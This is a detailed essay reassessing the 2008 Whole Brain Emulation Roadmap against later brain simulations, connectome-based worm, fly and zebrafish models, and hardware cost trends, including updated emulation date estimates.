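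The level 4 estimate has a different problem. It allows 10⁴ FLOPS per synapse, enough to update every synapse at every step, but most synapses receive nothing most of the time. The roadmap's chapter on neural simulation includes a formula that takes this into account:

operations per simulated second = *c*ᵤ*N*/Δ*t* + *c*ₚ*FNp*

Here *N* is the number of neurons, Δ*t* the time step, *F* the firing rate and *p* the number of synapses per neuron. Updating a neuron once takes *c*ᵤ operations, and delivering one spike to one synapse takes *c*ₚ. If an update takes 50 operations, ten times what the simplest spiking neuron requires, and a delivery takes two, then the roadmap's 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, simulated in steps of a millisecond at 7 spikes a second, require about 2×10¹⁶ operations per second. This is a fiftieth of the 10¹⁸ the roadmap gives for level 4.

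Real machines nevertheless need far more rated speed than the projection allows. The graphics processors that ran the Digital Twin Brain have a combined peak of 1.26×10¹⁷ FLOPS, and the simulation ran 65 times slower than real time. Simulating its 47.8 trillion synapses in real time would therefore take about 170,000 FLOPS of peak speed per synapse, 17 times the 10⁴ allowed at level 4. By the formula above, the arithmetic for one simulated second should have taken that machine about 0.04 seconds. The simulation took 65 seconds, so the processors must have spent nearly all their time on something other than arithmetic.

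### Waiting for memory and messages

Delivering a spike takes very little calculation because the computer only adds a small amount to each target neuron's input. But because the targets are scattered, each addition may require a slow fetch from memory or a message to another processor. Lu and colleagues, like Zanichelli and colleagues, conclude that communication and memory access are what limit brain simulation.

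The measured arithmetic speeds are a small fraction of the processors' peak. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops on nodes with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaflops, or 1.1%. The mouse cortex run used roughly 2% of Fugaku's peak.

Feng and colleagues found that each of their program's roughly 295,000 processes sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message contained only 357 bytes, while network links reach full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Messages this small would use about 4% of the network's capacity, so the team passed spikes through relay processes, which bundle together those going the same way. The program can also send most spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work, because the model includes the time a real nerve signal takes to arrive, which averaged about 76 time steps.

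This made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software. When the team ran the whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, the program achieved 94% of the ideal speedup. With a model of half the brain, efficiency fell to 71% on the largest number of nodes, because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while they communicated. Adding processors therefore speeds up a model of a given size only up to a point, so real time is harder to reach than you would expect from the size of the machines.

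Memory limits the size of the model. The full CerebroSim model needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory, and these together have about 2,650 terabytes. At the roadmap's 8 bytes per connection, 100 trillion synapses would take only 800 terabytes. Some of the extra space goes to the indexes each processor uses to find which of its neurons a spike should reach. Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 65% in a smaller test by leaving out empty index entries. They cut it to 22% by regenerating the synapses from a fixed random-number seed instead of storing them, much as Izhikevich had done in 2005.

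The Digital Twin Brain may not store its synapses in full either. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source, type and strength of each synapse, but Golosio and colleagues write that the model does not store individual synapses. The 14,012 graphics processors together have 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes per synapse. With up to 61 million neurons on each processor, identifying a synapse's source neuron alone takes 5 bytes. The tables could fit only if the program compressed them or kept some in the nodes' ordinary memory.

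Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that random models and emulations would need the same amount of storage, because most programs of the time stored their connections either way. The largest simulations can now save memory by regenerating connections from a rule instead of storing them. An emulation could not do this, because its connections would be measured in a scan. Any program also has to store synapses that change with experience. CerebroSim's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the evidence on plasticity too weak to model it across a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation without synaptic change would be like a severely confused person who could not form new memories.

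Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw the communication problem as well as the slowness of memory. In their chapter on simulation, they describe messages between processors as "a major bottleneck". An appendix includes John Fiala's estimate that a model with 100 trillion synapses would have to move 256,000 terabytes a second. The fast memory in the 18,432 LineShine nodes can move about 147,000 terabytes a second. But they based their projected dates only on arithmetic speed and memory size, and did not list communication among the likely obstacles in their closing discussion.

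Wiring measured from real brains could make the problem worse. Lu and colleagues' simulation based on human scans ran much slower than an artificial version in which each block of tissue connected to only two neighbours. Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate the network speed an emulation would need, partly because an estimate would require accurate connectomes.

### Blue Brain and the question of wiring

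The best-known simulation project in 2008 was Blue Brain, which began in July 2005 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it aimed to model mammalian brains at several scales, starting with a complete column of cortex in biological detail. The simulated column had about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 100 million synapses, and ran on 8,000 processors. According to Lu and colleagues, the project relied mainly on about 15,000 experiments on rat cortex. In 2015 Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, and many colleagues published a reconstruction and simulation of a small piece of neocortex in the journal *Cell*.

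Blue Brain did not lead directly to a whole-brain simulation at that level of detail. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and built on Blue Brain, developed its whole-brain tools around The Virtual Brain, software that models the average behaviour of groups of neurons. This is level 3 on the roadmap's scale, less detailed than even the simple spiking models. Other groups have since taken detailed modelling further. The Allen Institute mentions models of a column of mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, and the mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku has about 1,000 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's 2008 column.

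All these projects are open to the criticism that a model can have as many neurons as a brain without being any closer to an emulation, because emulation requires the connections of a particular brain. Lu and colleagues made a similar point about earlier simulations with billions of neurons, whose wiring they considered too simple to have anything to do with the human brain. The same objection applies in a weaker form to their own model and CerebroSim. CerebroSim divides the brain into 19,968 blocks, and MRI supplies at most one connection strength for each pair, or about 400 million numbers. With 100 trillion synapses, that is one measured number for every 250,000 synapses, and the program generates the rest at random. Running it with a different random seed would produce a different simulated brain that fits the scan equally well.

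The researchers reply that such models are useful before the wiring is known. Lu and colleagues adjusted theirs to match brain scans of people doing a visual task, and the simulated signals had a correlation of more than 0.65 with the real ones. Feng and colleagues want to study epilepsy by comparing a healthy version of their model with a diseased one. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute sees the mouse cortex run as evidence that much larger models are achievable. Tadashi Yamazaki called the run "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

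This suggests the models are useful, but it does not bring them closer to the roadmap's definition of emulation. The correlation of 0.65 with brain scans is based on the average activity of blocks containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different wirings could produce the same result. A stronger argument for the models is that some of their engineering would carry over, since an emulation would also have to deliver spikes across thousands of nodes. The relay method would still work because it does not depend on where the connections come from, but regenerating synapses works only for invented connections. Simulators also need new software to read in measured wiring. Golosio and colleagues' program builds its network from rules before every run, and they list loading a complete connectome from a file as future work.

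## Has any animal been emulated, as the roadmap thought possible?

In the roadmap's closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no sign of "any obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". Seventeen years later, Schons (2025) wrote in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that no brain model should yet count as fully biologically accurate. That includes the models of a worm with about 300 neurons.

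A lack of computing power does not explain this. The 2008 claim that computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies was sound. According to Schons, a modern laptop can comfortably run a brain model the size of an insect's. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought a honey bee (950,000 neurons) and the sea slug *Aplysia* (20,000) could feasibly be emulated, at least with fairly simple models.

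The roadmap's arithmetic for these two animals seems to contain an error. Using its cautious trend in computer prices, the roadmap projected a bee emulation 51 years before a human one and a slug emulation 61 years before. These numbers fit if it divided each animal's neuron count by 10¹⁴, an estimate of the number of human synapses. Dividing by 10¹¹, the number of human neurons, gives 32 and 43 years. With that correction, $1 million would have bought enough computing speed for a spiking model of the bee in about 2010 instead of 1991, so the claim was still nearly right in 2008.

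### Fifteen milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom set out fifteen milestones on the way to a human emulation:

- Ground truth models: test cases in which researchers already know the right answer.
- Appropriate level: finding out how much detail a model needs to behave like a brain.
- Full cell simulation: a complete model of one cell, useful as a test but not strictly necessary.
- Body simulation: a virtual body and surroundings, ideally good enough to fool a real animal connected to them.
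- Simulation hardware: special computers, if ordinary ones prove inadequate.
- Organism simulation: an animal's nervous system, body and surroundings modelled together, using data about the species instead of one individual.
- Function deduction: proof that a scan reveals all the relevant functional properties at some level of detail.
- Complete inventory: a database of a nervous system that includes the electrical properties of its cells and synapses.
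- Automated pipeline: a system that turns a tissue sample into a simulation of that tissue without much human work.
- Partial emulation: a complete emulation of one part of a nervous system, such as the retina, from a scan.
- Eutelic organism emulation: an emulation of an animal whose nervous system is the same in every individual, such as the worm *C. elegans*.
- Invertebrate emulation: an emulated snail or insect that can learn.
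- Small mammal, large mammal and human emulation, which make up the last three.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

*C. elegans* was the obvious animal to start with. It is a millimetre long, and its wiring diagram, published in 1986, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 nerve-to-muscle connections and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). Any laboratory could use these data to try to build a model, and several did.

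One difficulty is that the diagram combines data from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so it does not describe any single worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. These differences might not matter for emulating a typical worm, but they would for emulating a particular one.

The lack of electrical measurements is more serious. Most of the worm's neurons do not seem to spike, so a modeller cannot simply use the standard model of a spiking neuron. Physiologists can measure a neuron's currents directly by patch clamping, which involves pressing a fine glass pipette against its membrane. In the worm, this means cutting through the tough outer layer and holding the animal still, and it yields data on only one or a few cells at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the worm still lacked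 detailed electrophysiology, probably because its neurons are so small. The 2025 report lists the same gap.

Recordings from living worms are also too few and sampled too slowly to fill it. The largest set that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in detail covers about 60 freely moving animals over a total of about 1,000 minutes, with about 150 head neurons recorded 1.7 times a second.

Early worm models relied on guesses for the missing values. A 2005 model of the worm's movement estimated them with machine learning. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the wiring diagram with models of ion channels and a simulated body. It had recordings for only a small subset of the channels and used data from other species for the rest. The simulated worm could perform basic crawling, but it could not react to what it touched or smelled because signals ran only from the neurons to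 the body.

BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, closed that loop. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it was built in four steps:

1. The team modelled 136 neurons, divided into compartments smaller than 2 micrometres, with 14 types of ion channel.
2. They checked the models of five neurons against patch-clamp recordings, and set the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.
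3. A program adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms.
4. The team connected the network to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid, which fed sensory signals back to the neurons.

The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. When the team deleted the neurons' branches, or their synapses and gap junctions, the network's activity became disordered and the worm moved forward less well. This suggests the movement depends on the modelled structure.

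The match with recorded activity is weaker evidence. The model's pattern of correlations was close to the real one, but the program had chosen the synapses to produce realistic activity, and a network with many adjustable synapses can fit such a pattern in more than one way. BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half the worm's neurons and performs only one kind of behaviour. Schons described the behaviour of both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm as limited and often inaccurate, though remarkable for the money available.

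Researchers who don't model the biology need a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues' networks could predict worm activity about 20 seconds ahead. From their results, they estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many as they had.

### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, but models of its brain have made more testable predictions. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an early attempt from 2019. Its 20,089 neurons came from a database of images, and a program had to predict which of them were connected.

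FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain removed the need to guess. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it to build a spiking model of 127,400 neurons, at level 4 on the roadmap's scale. Each neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, the voltage of every neuron it connects to changes in proportion to

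*W* × number of synapses × (+1 or −1)

In the model, a neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Acetylcholine is excitatory, and GABA and glutamate are inhibitory. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, which modulate other cells in a real fly, also count as excitatory.

*W* is the effect of a single synapse, and it has the same size everywhere in the brain. It is the only value the team fitted, and they took the others, such as how fast the voltage leaks, from earlier studies of flies. They chose *W* so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

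Many of the tests concerned this feeding reflex. The team first compared the model with ten types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to the reflex. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, to see which made the proboscis extend, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| Test | Model correct |
|---|---|
| Known types that respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
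| Known types that can trigger extension | 8 of 10 |
| Known types that extension requires | 3 of 5 |
| Types in the 106-type screen that the model expected to trigger extension | 10 of 11 |
| Types in the screen that did trigger extension | 10 of 14 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types in the screen, or 95%, but 92 of the types did nothing, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. The model also found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm. This is a better measure of its accuracy, and still a strong result for a model with one fitted parameter.

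The wiring clearly contributed to the model's results. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The model also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, labelled by the receptor Ir94e, discourages feeding but cannot override a strong taste of sugar.

Because the team had tuned *W* on the feeding circuit, they also tested the model on a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Activating the neurons that sense antennal movement switched on a small group of neurons already known to control grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues give the model a score of 91% on 164 predictions across all the tests. Shiu is one of that report's authors, so their assessment is not independent.

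Two of the errors show what the model lacks. A neuron type called Phantom triggers extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup, which helps drive MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula fires at rest in a living fly, so silencing it allows extension. In the model, no neuron fires until the team activates something, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

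The other is a cell type called Usnea, which is important for feeding in experiments but has little effect in the model. When the team blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably works partly through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

The model also has no gap junctions, no learning and no body, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. Even their strongest sugar signal made only 455 neurons fire, less than 0.4% of the brain. The tests therefore support the model as an account of short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, but they show little about how the fly chooses between feeding, fighting and sleeping.

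### Training a model of the fly's eye

A second fly model, from Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues' *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), covers the part of the optic lobe that detects motion. The optic lobe consists of nearly identical columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. The team combined several partial reconstructions into one standard column and repeated it 721 times, which gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

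Here too, the strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, but the effect of each synapse depends on the types of the two cells it connects. Each cell type also has its own resting voltage and response speed. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million if the team had not known the wiring.

The team used deep learning to set these numbers, rather than fitting them to recordings of neurons. They showed the model scenes from an animated film and adjusted the numbers until a small decoding network could read from the model's activity how things in the scene were moving. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. The trained models, taken together, correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 cells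 detect the direction of motion, as they are known to do. Altogether the team compared the model with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

The team tested which information the model needed by removing parts of it. A version with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still got the light preferences right but predicted direction poorly. A trained version with only a rough table of which cell types connect generally predicted activity poorly. Building a model of this circuit therefore requires both the detailed wiring and knowledge of the task.

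This approach has two limits for emulation. First, the 50 models that the team trained on the same wiring arrived at a variety of settings that performed about equally well, the same ambiguity that researchers had found in models of single neurons before 2008. The best single model got only 30 of the 32 light preferences right. Second, the method depends on knowing what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is one of the best-understood tasks in neuroscience, but nobody could write down a similar training task for the circuit that stores a fly's memory of a fight it lost.

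Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried to predict function from the wiring of the optic lobe, without a training task. He predicted that six other cell types help the fly see shapes, because their connections suggest they respond to lines at particular angles. This prediction still needs experimental testing.

### Virtual bodies and "uploaded" flies

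An emulated fly also needs a body. Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect simulating one to hold the field back, and they were right. NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly made from X-ray scans, has 65 body segments and can walk, groom and follow a scent around obstacles. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues published another virtual fly that walks and flies along paths copied from real flies, including sharp turns.

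Scanned wiring contributes very little to these movements. Vaxenburg and colleagues used reward and imitation to train an artificial neural network to control the body. NeuroMechFly relies on controllers that its developers designed or trained. But its 2024 version used the motion-detection model of Lappalainen and colleagues when the virtual fly followed another fly, so one stage between the eye and the legs came from a connectome.

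Anyone who presents an "uploaded" fly therefore has to show where its behaviour comes from. If someone connected the whole-brain model to one of these bodies, the result could look like a living fly even if the brain did little more than switch a trained walking program on and off. FlyWire's images contain the brain but not the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, so a walking fly built from its map needs another source of leg movements. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding as a test partly because its motor neurons lie inside the scanned volume, whereas many other behaviours depend on neurons that run into the cord and are cut off in the images.

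A convincing demonstration would use wiring that extends from the senses to the muscles, as the newer male map does. Its developers would also have to show that scrambling the wiring destroys the behaviour, and that the simulated fly responds correctly to situations it was not trained on.

### Larval zebrafish, recorded and scanned

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons, which spike like those of mammals. Because the larvae are transparent, researchers can record activity from most of the brain, which is much harder in an adult fly.

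The most useful dataset so far comes from the ZAPBench project, which published two hours of recordings from one fish in 2025. They capture the activity of more than 70,000 neurons about once a second. Gel held the fish's head still while it watched moving stripes, dots and flashes of light under nine conditions. Researchers have also scanned this fish's brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its wiring diagram to be ready in about a year.

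ZAPBench is also a contest in which programs predict what follows a stretch of recorded activity. A program's score is the average difference between its prediction and the recording. The developers kept parts of the recording, including the entire ninth condition, out of the training data.

The video model of Immer and colleagues predicts the microscope's three-dimensional images without first separating them into neurons. It was more accurate than programs that worked with separate neurons when both received only a short stretch of past activity. With a longer stretch, the two approaches scored about the same. In the unseen ninth condition, the video model performed better on the next step than on longer forecasts. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction remains difficult, particularly with longer stretches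 of past activity.

The video model contains no neurons, synapses or senses, so even a perfect score would not make it an emulation. The recordings are also about a hundred times too slow to track the fastest neurons. The benchmark will be more informative once the wiring diagram is ready, because researchers can then test whether using the fish's own connections improves a model's predictions of its activity.

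Other zebrafish models cover single abilities. A simple model of about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses, built from a scan of part of one fish's brainstem, correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. Another model, simZFish, copies the reflex that keeps a fish in place when the scene around it moves. Each of its units represents a population of neurons. A swimming robot with simZFish built in held its position in flowing water using only its cameras.

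### How close do these models come to emulation?

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible successes on a scale. Levels 3 to 5 concern working models of a whole brain:

- Level 3, functional brain emulation: the model produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state.
- Level 4, species generic emulation: the model shows the species' full range of behaviour and can learn as the animal does.
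- Level 5, individual emulation: the model resembles the brain it came from more than any other brain, and keeps most of its memories and skills.

None of the models reaches level 3. The whole-brain fly model comes closest in size, but it stays silent until someone stimulates it, unlike a sleeping or waking brain. BAAIWorm's activity is more realistic, but it includes only 45% of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90%. The model of the fly's visual system and the fish models either cover too little of the brain or leave out its neurons.

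Level 4 is further away because it requires learning, and none of these models learns from experience as an animal does. The model of the fly's visual system is trained, but this is done to find unknown values, and the training stops before the tests begin.

Level 5 requires an animal that researchers have both studied alive and scanned. The fly model uses the wiring of one fly, but the team tested it on other flies, so the results cannot show whether the model resembles the fly it was based on. The ZAPBench fish currently offers the best chance of such a test.

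The 2025 report also introduced a minimum standard for counting a model as an emulation. Schons, who led the report, uses a version with seven requirements, which the table applies to four models.

| Requirement | BAAIWorm | Whole-brain fly model | Fly visual system | simZFish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified wiring of all neurons | no, 136 of 300 neurons | brain only, no nerve cord | no, one part of the brain | no |
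| Varied neurons and other cells | neurons only | neurons only | neurons only | no |
| Growth and loss of connections | no | no | no | no |
| Neurons with several compartments | yes | no | one cell type only | no |
| Interacting neuromodulators | no | no | no | no |
| Millisecond timing | yes | yes | partly, no spikes | no, average rates |
| Virtual body | yes | no | no, though NeuroMechFly uses it | yes, and a robot |

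BAAIWorm meets three of the seven requirements and the whole-brain fly model fully meets only one, but the fly model has passed far more tests against new experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy many requirements and still be inaccurate.

Some of the seven requirements may also be stricter than necessary. The list includes cells other than neurons, though nobody has established whether an emulation needs them, and it requires more than spiking models, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered a serious option. Schons calls it a working definition. But a more lenient list would not change the result, because the models also fail requirements that hardly anyone disputes, such as learning and including most of the neurons.

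### The milestones so far

| Milestone | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth models | partly met | Well-studied worm and fly circuits serve as checks, but no animal has a full set of measurements. |
| Appropriate level | unmet | Spiking models suffice for some fly reflexes, but the level a whole brain needs is unknown. |
| Full cell simulation | not scored | The roadmap treats it as optional. |
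| Body simulation | partly met | Detailed worm, fly and fish bodies exist, but their developers tested them by comparing movements, not by fooling an animal. |
| Simulation hardware | met for insects | Ordinary computers are fast enough. |
| Organism simulation | partly met | BAAIWorm joins brain, body and surroundings, with under half the neurons and one behaviour. |
| Function deduction | unmet | Wiring predicts some functions but not all the relevant properties. |
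| Complete inventory | unmet | Most of the worm's neurons lack electrical measurements. |
| Automated pipeline | partly met | Software does most of the work, but FlyWire still needed 33 person-years of proofreading. |
| Partial emulation | partly met | Fly models reproduce feeding, grooming and motion detection in simplified form. |
| Eutelic organism emulation | unmet | No worm model covers the whole nervous system and range of behaviour. |
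| Invertebrate emulation | unmet | No fly model learns. |
| Small mammal emulation | unmet | The detailed mouse cortex simulation used statistical wiring. |
| Large mammal emulation | unmet | No synapse-level scan of a whole brain exists. |
| Human emulation | unmet | No synapse-level scan of a whole brain exists. |

The fly is further along than the worm on several of these milestones, which partly supports the roadmap's advice. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the worm's small neurons made it difficult to study, and suggested freshwater snails and fruit flies instead. They also remarked that the first emulated organism might be more complex than a worm. Work on the fly has been productive, mainly because researchers can switch chosen types of its neurons on and off. Molluscs have not received the same attention, and none is among the five organisms that the 2025 report covers.

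### Why the wiring was not enough

Right after their claim about invertebrates, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the networks in even modestly complex brains were still largely unknown, and that a detailed anatomical map of a small one would be "a critical first step". This was true of the fly, whose map quickly led to models that make good predictions. But the worm's map was already 22 years old in 2008, and modelers of the worm lacked other kinds of information.

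Three of these gaps matter most. Without electrical measurements, modellers have to guess how each neuron responds to its inputs, or fit the values to recordings that many different values would match. The worm and fly models both leave out neuromodulators, and the fly model's error over Usnea shows that this can affect even a simple reflex. The third gap is the rules by which synapses change. The roadmap's test for an invertebrate emulation was to train an animal, scan it and check whether the copy remembered its training. A model with fixed connections might pass if the scan captured the strength of every synapse, but it could not learn afterwards.

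These gaps were apparent in 2008. The roadmap uses the worm as its example when defining a complete inventory, which includes the electrical properties of the worm's cells and synapses. But its closing discussion, which makes the claim about invertebrates, does not count the lack of these data as an obstacle. The claim is true if "attempting" only means starting work, because several groups did start. As a prediction of how soon someone would succeed, it was too optimistic.

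Some researchers are working on ways to collect the missing data. For the fly, Pospisil and colleagues proposed stimulating neurons and measuring how strongly each affects the others. The fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. If neurons directly affect each other only where they share a synapse, the number to test falls to about 2 million. The worm experiments described earlier cast some doubt on that assumption, because signals passed between neurons that no synapse connects.

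The main defence of the roadmap is that very few people have tried to emulate an animal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. No large organisation is devoted to emulating the worm. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called in 2021 for an institute to bring the necessary specialists together. In 2023 another group proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments, but it has published no plan for funding them. Fly research shows how much organised effort can do. Before FlyWire's map, a partial map of one fly's brain had already taken an estimated 50 to 100 person-years of funded proofreading.

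This argument is much stronger for the years since about 2020 than for 2008. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005. In 2021 they introduced coloured markers that identify nearly all the worm's neurons by name, and in 2023 they introduced worms in which they can both stimulate and record every neuron with light. A well-funded project in 2008 would have had to invent most of these tools before collecting the data.

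## Is a human emulation before mid-century still on course?

Sandberg and Bostrom ended their chapter on computer requirements with the rough conclusion that "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century" if electrophysiological models (level 5 in the roadmap, the compartment model) are enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

The roadmap does not specify a budget or price trend for this claim, and the dates in its tables vary widely with both. A project with $1 million to spend on a computer for a level 5 human model would have to wait until 2068 on the cautious commodity trend, or until 2033 on the supercomputer trend. With $1 billion, the dates are 2049 and 2022. The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early because of the misplaced price of Roadrunner, but the corrected dates still fall before 2050. On the cautious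 trend, the mid-century claim holds only for the billion-dollar project, and only by one year.

The claim also depends on level 5 being detailed enough. If a model also had to track metabolites (level 6), the cautious date for $1 billion would be 2068. The experts at the 2007 workshop mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. John Fiala thought fully capturing what ion channels and signalling molecules contribute would probably take level 6 or finer.

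### A date for the computer only

Each date in the tables is the year when a given sum would buy enough memory or computing speed. Sandberg and Bostrom described these as the earliest possible dates, assuming computers kept improving at the usual rate. The roadmap gives no comparable dates for the other parts of the work. For scanning, it estimates only when a faster type of microscope would arrive, not when the thousand machines needed for a human brain would be built. It gives no date or duration for tracing the cells and working out their properties.

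The Roadmap's conclusion treats the earliest date for one component, the computer, as a date by which the whole project should be possible. That follows only if scanning, tracing and the neuroscience are also ready by then. Sandberg and Bostrom had some reason to hope they would be, because they thought the technologies could develop in parallel, with none having to come first, and that progress in one would stimulate the others. But they also warned that slow progress in one area could hold back the rest.

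### The same calculation with observed prices

The roadmap's method is easy to repeat with the growth in speed per dollar since 2008. Here it is for a level 5 human model and a budget of $1 billion:

1. If El Capitan cost $600 million, the middle of the plausible range, it offered 2.9 billion FLOPS per dollar in late 2024, and speed per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.7 years since Roadrunner.
2. Level 5 needs 10²² FLOPS. For $1 billion, that means 10¹³ FLOPS per dollar, about 3,400 times what El Capitan offered.
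3. A 3,400-fold increase is a little over three and a half tenfold steps. At 6.7 years each, they take 23.7 years from late 2024, which gives 2049.

The table repeats this calculation for the other cases. The roadmap estimates that a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so emulating a mouse needs a thousandth of the computing speed. A mouse emulation on a $1 million computer therefore has the same date as a human emulation on a $1 billion computer. The last column shows how the dates change if El Capitan cost as little as $300 million or as much as $1 billion.

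| Model | Budget | Roadmap, commodity trend | Observed trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, level 4 | $1 million | 2042 | 2042 | 2038–2045 |
| Human, level 4 | $1 billion | 2023 | 2022 | 2020–2023 |
| Human, level 5 | $1 million | 2068 | 2069 | 2062–2075 |
| Human, level 5 | $1 billion | 2049 | 2049 | 2044–2053 |
| Mouse, level 4 | $1 million | 2023 | 2022 | 2020–2023 |
| Mouse, level 4 | $1 billion | 2004 | before 2008 | before 2008 |
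| Mouse, level 5 | $1 million | 2049 | 2049 | 2044–2053 |
| Mouse, level 5 | $1 billion | 2030 | 2028 | 2026–2030 |

The cautious dates have hardly moved in eighteen years, because the observed growth was close to the commodity trend. Correcting for inflation would make the observed dates a few years earlier. The forecast is therefore still on course on its own terms. The computer for a level 5 human emulation should cost about $1 billion around 2049, and the one for a mouse should reach that price about twenty years earlier.

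The price of memory matters only for small budgets. A level 4 model needs 8,000 terabytes, which would cost $190 million to $350 million in the newest high-bandwidth memory, within a $1 billion budget. To fit a $1 million budget, the price would have to fall to $0.125 a gigabyte. It would reach that level between about 2040 and 2050 if it fell from 2025 retail prices, before the shortage, at the slow rate seen since 2010.

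The weaker assumption is that a program can use a computer's full rated speed, since real brain simulations fall far short of it. The Digital Twin Brain needed about 170,000 FLOPS of peak speed per synapse to run in real time. At that rate, a level 4 model with 10¹⁵ synapses would need 1.7×10²⁰ FLOPS, 170 times the roadmap's figure, and the year when $1 billion would buy the computer moves from 2022 to about 2037. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku used only about 2% of the machine's peak. At the same efficiency, a level 5 human model would need a rated speed of about 4.5×10²³ FLOPS, and the $1 billion date would move from 2049 to about 2060. Better programs could recover some of this loss, but falling prices alone would not.

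The Roadmap also leaves out electricity. At JUPITER's efficiency and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering a level 5 model would cost about $140 billion a year, while the computer itself would cost $1 billion.

Other changes would bring the dates forward. A project that accepted an emulation running ten times slower than a brain could start 6.7 years earlier. If every calculation could use 8-bit numbers, the gain would be smaller than the advertised speeds suggest. If Lux cost $1 billion, extrapolating from its 8-bit peak speed gives a level 5 computer at that price around 2045 instead of 2049.

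None of these dates is a prediction of when a scanned human brain will be available to emulate. At today's best net microscope speed, a thousand microscopes would need 12 years to scan a human brain if only a tenth of it needed full resolution, and more than a century if all of it did.

### Where the 50% by 2064 comes from

The 2008 roadmap does not attach a probability to any date. A figure of 50% by 2064 sometimes gets credited to it, but the number comes from a later working paper by one of its authors. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew the uncertain quantities at random, worked out when emulation would arrive, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each run went as follows:

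1. The program picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology and varying by about one level. The roadmap's tables then give the computing speed it requires.
2. It picks a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past computer prices. The curve rises steeply and then levels off, because physical limits must eventually stop the trend. Where it crosses the required speed for that budget, the hardware is ready.
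4. It picks a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning begins. The scanning technology takes about 10 more years, with a standard deviation of 10.
5. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a model starts in the same year, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

The median arrival date for a human emulation was 2064, and half of the successful runs reached it between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

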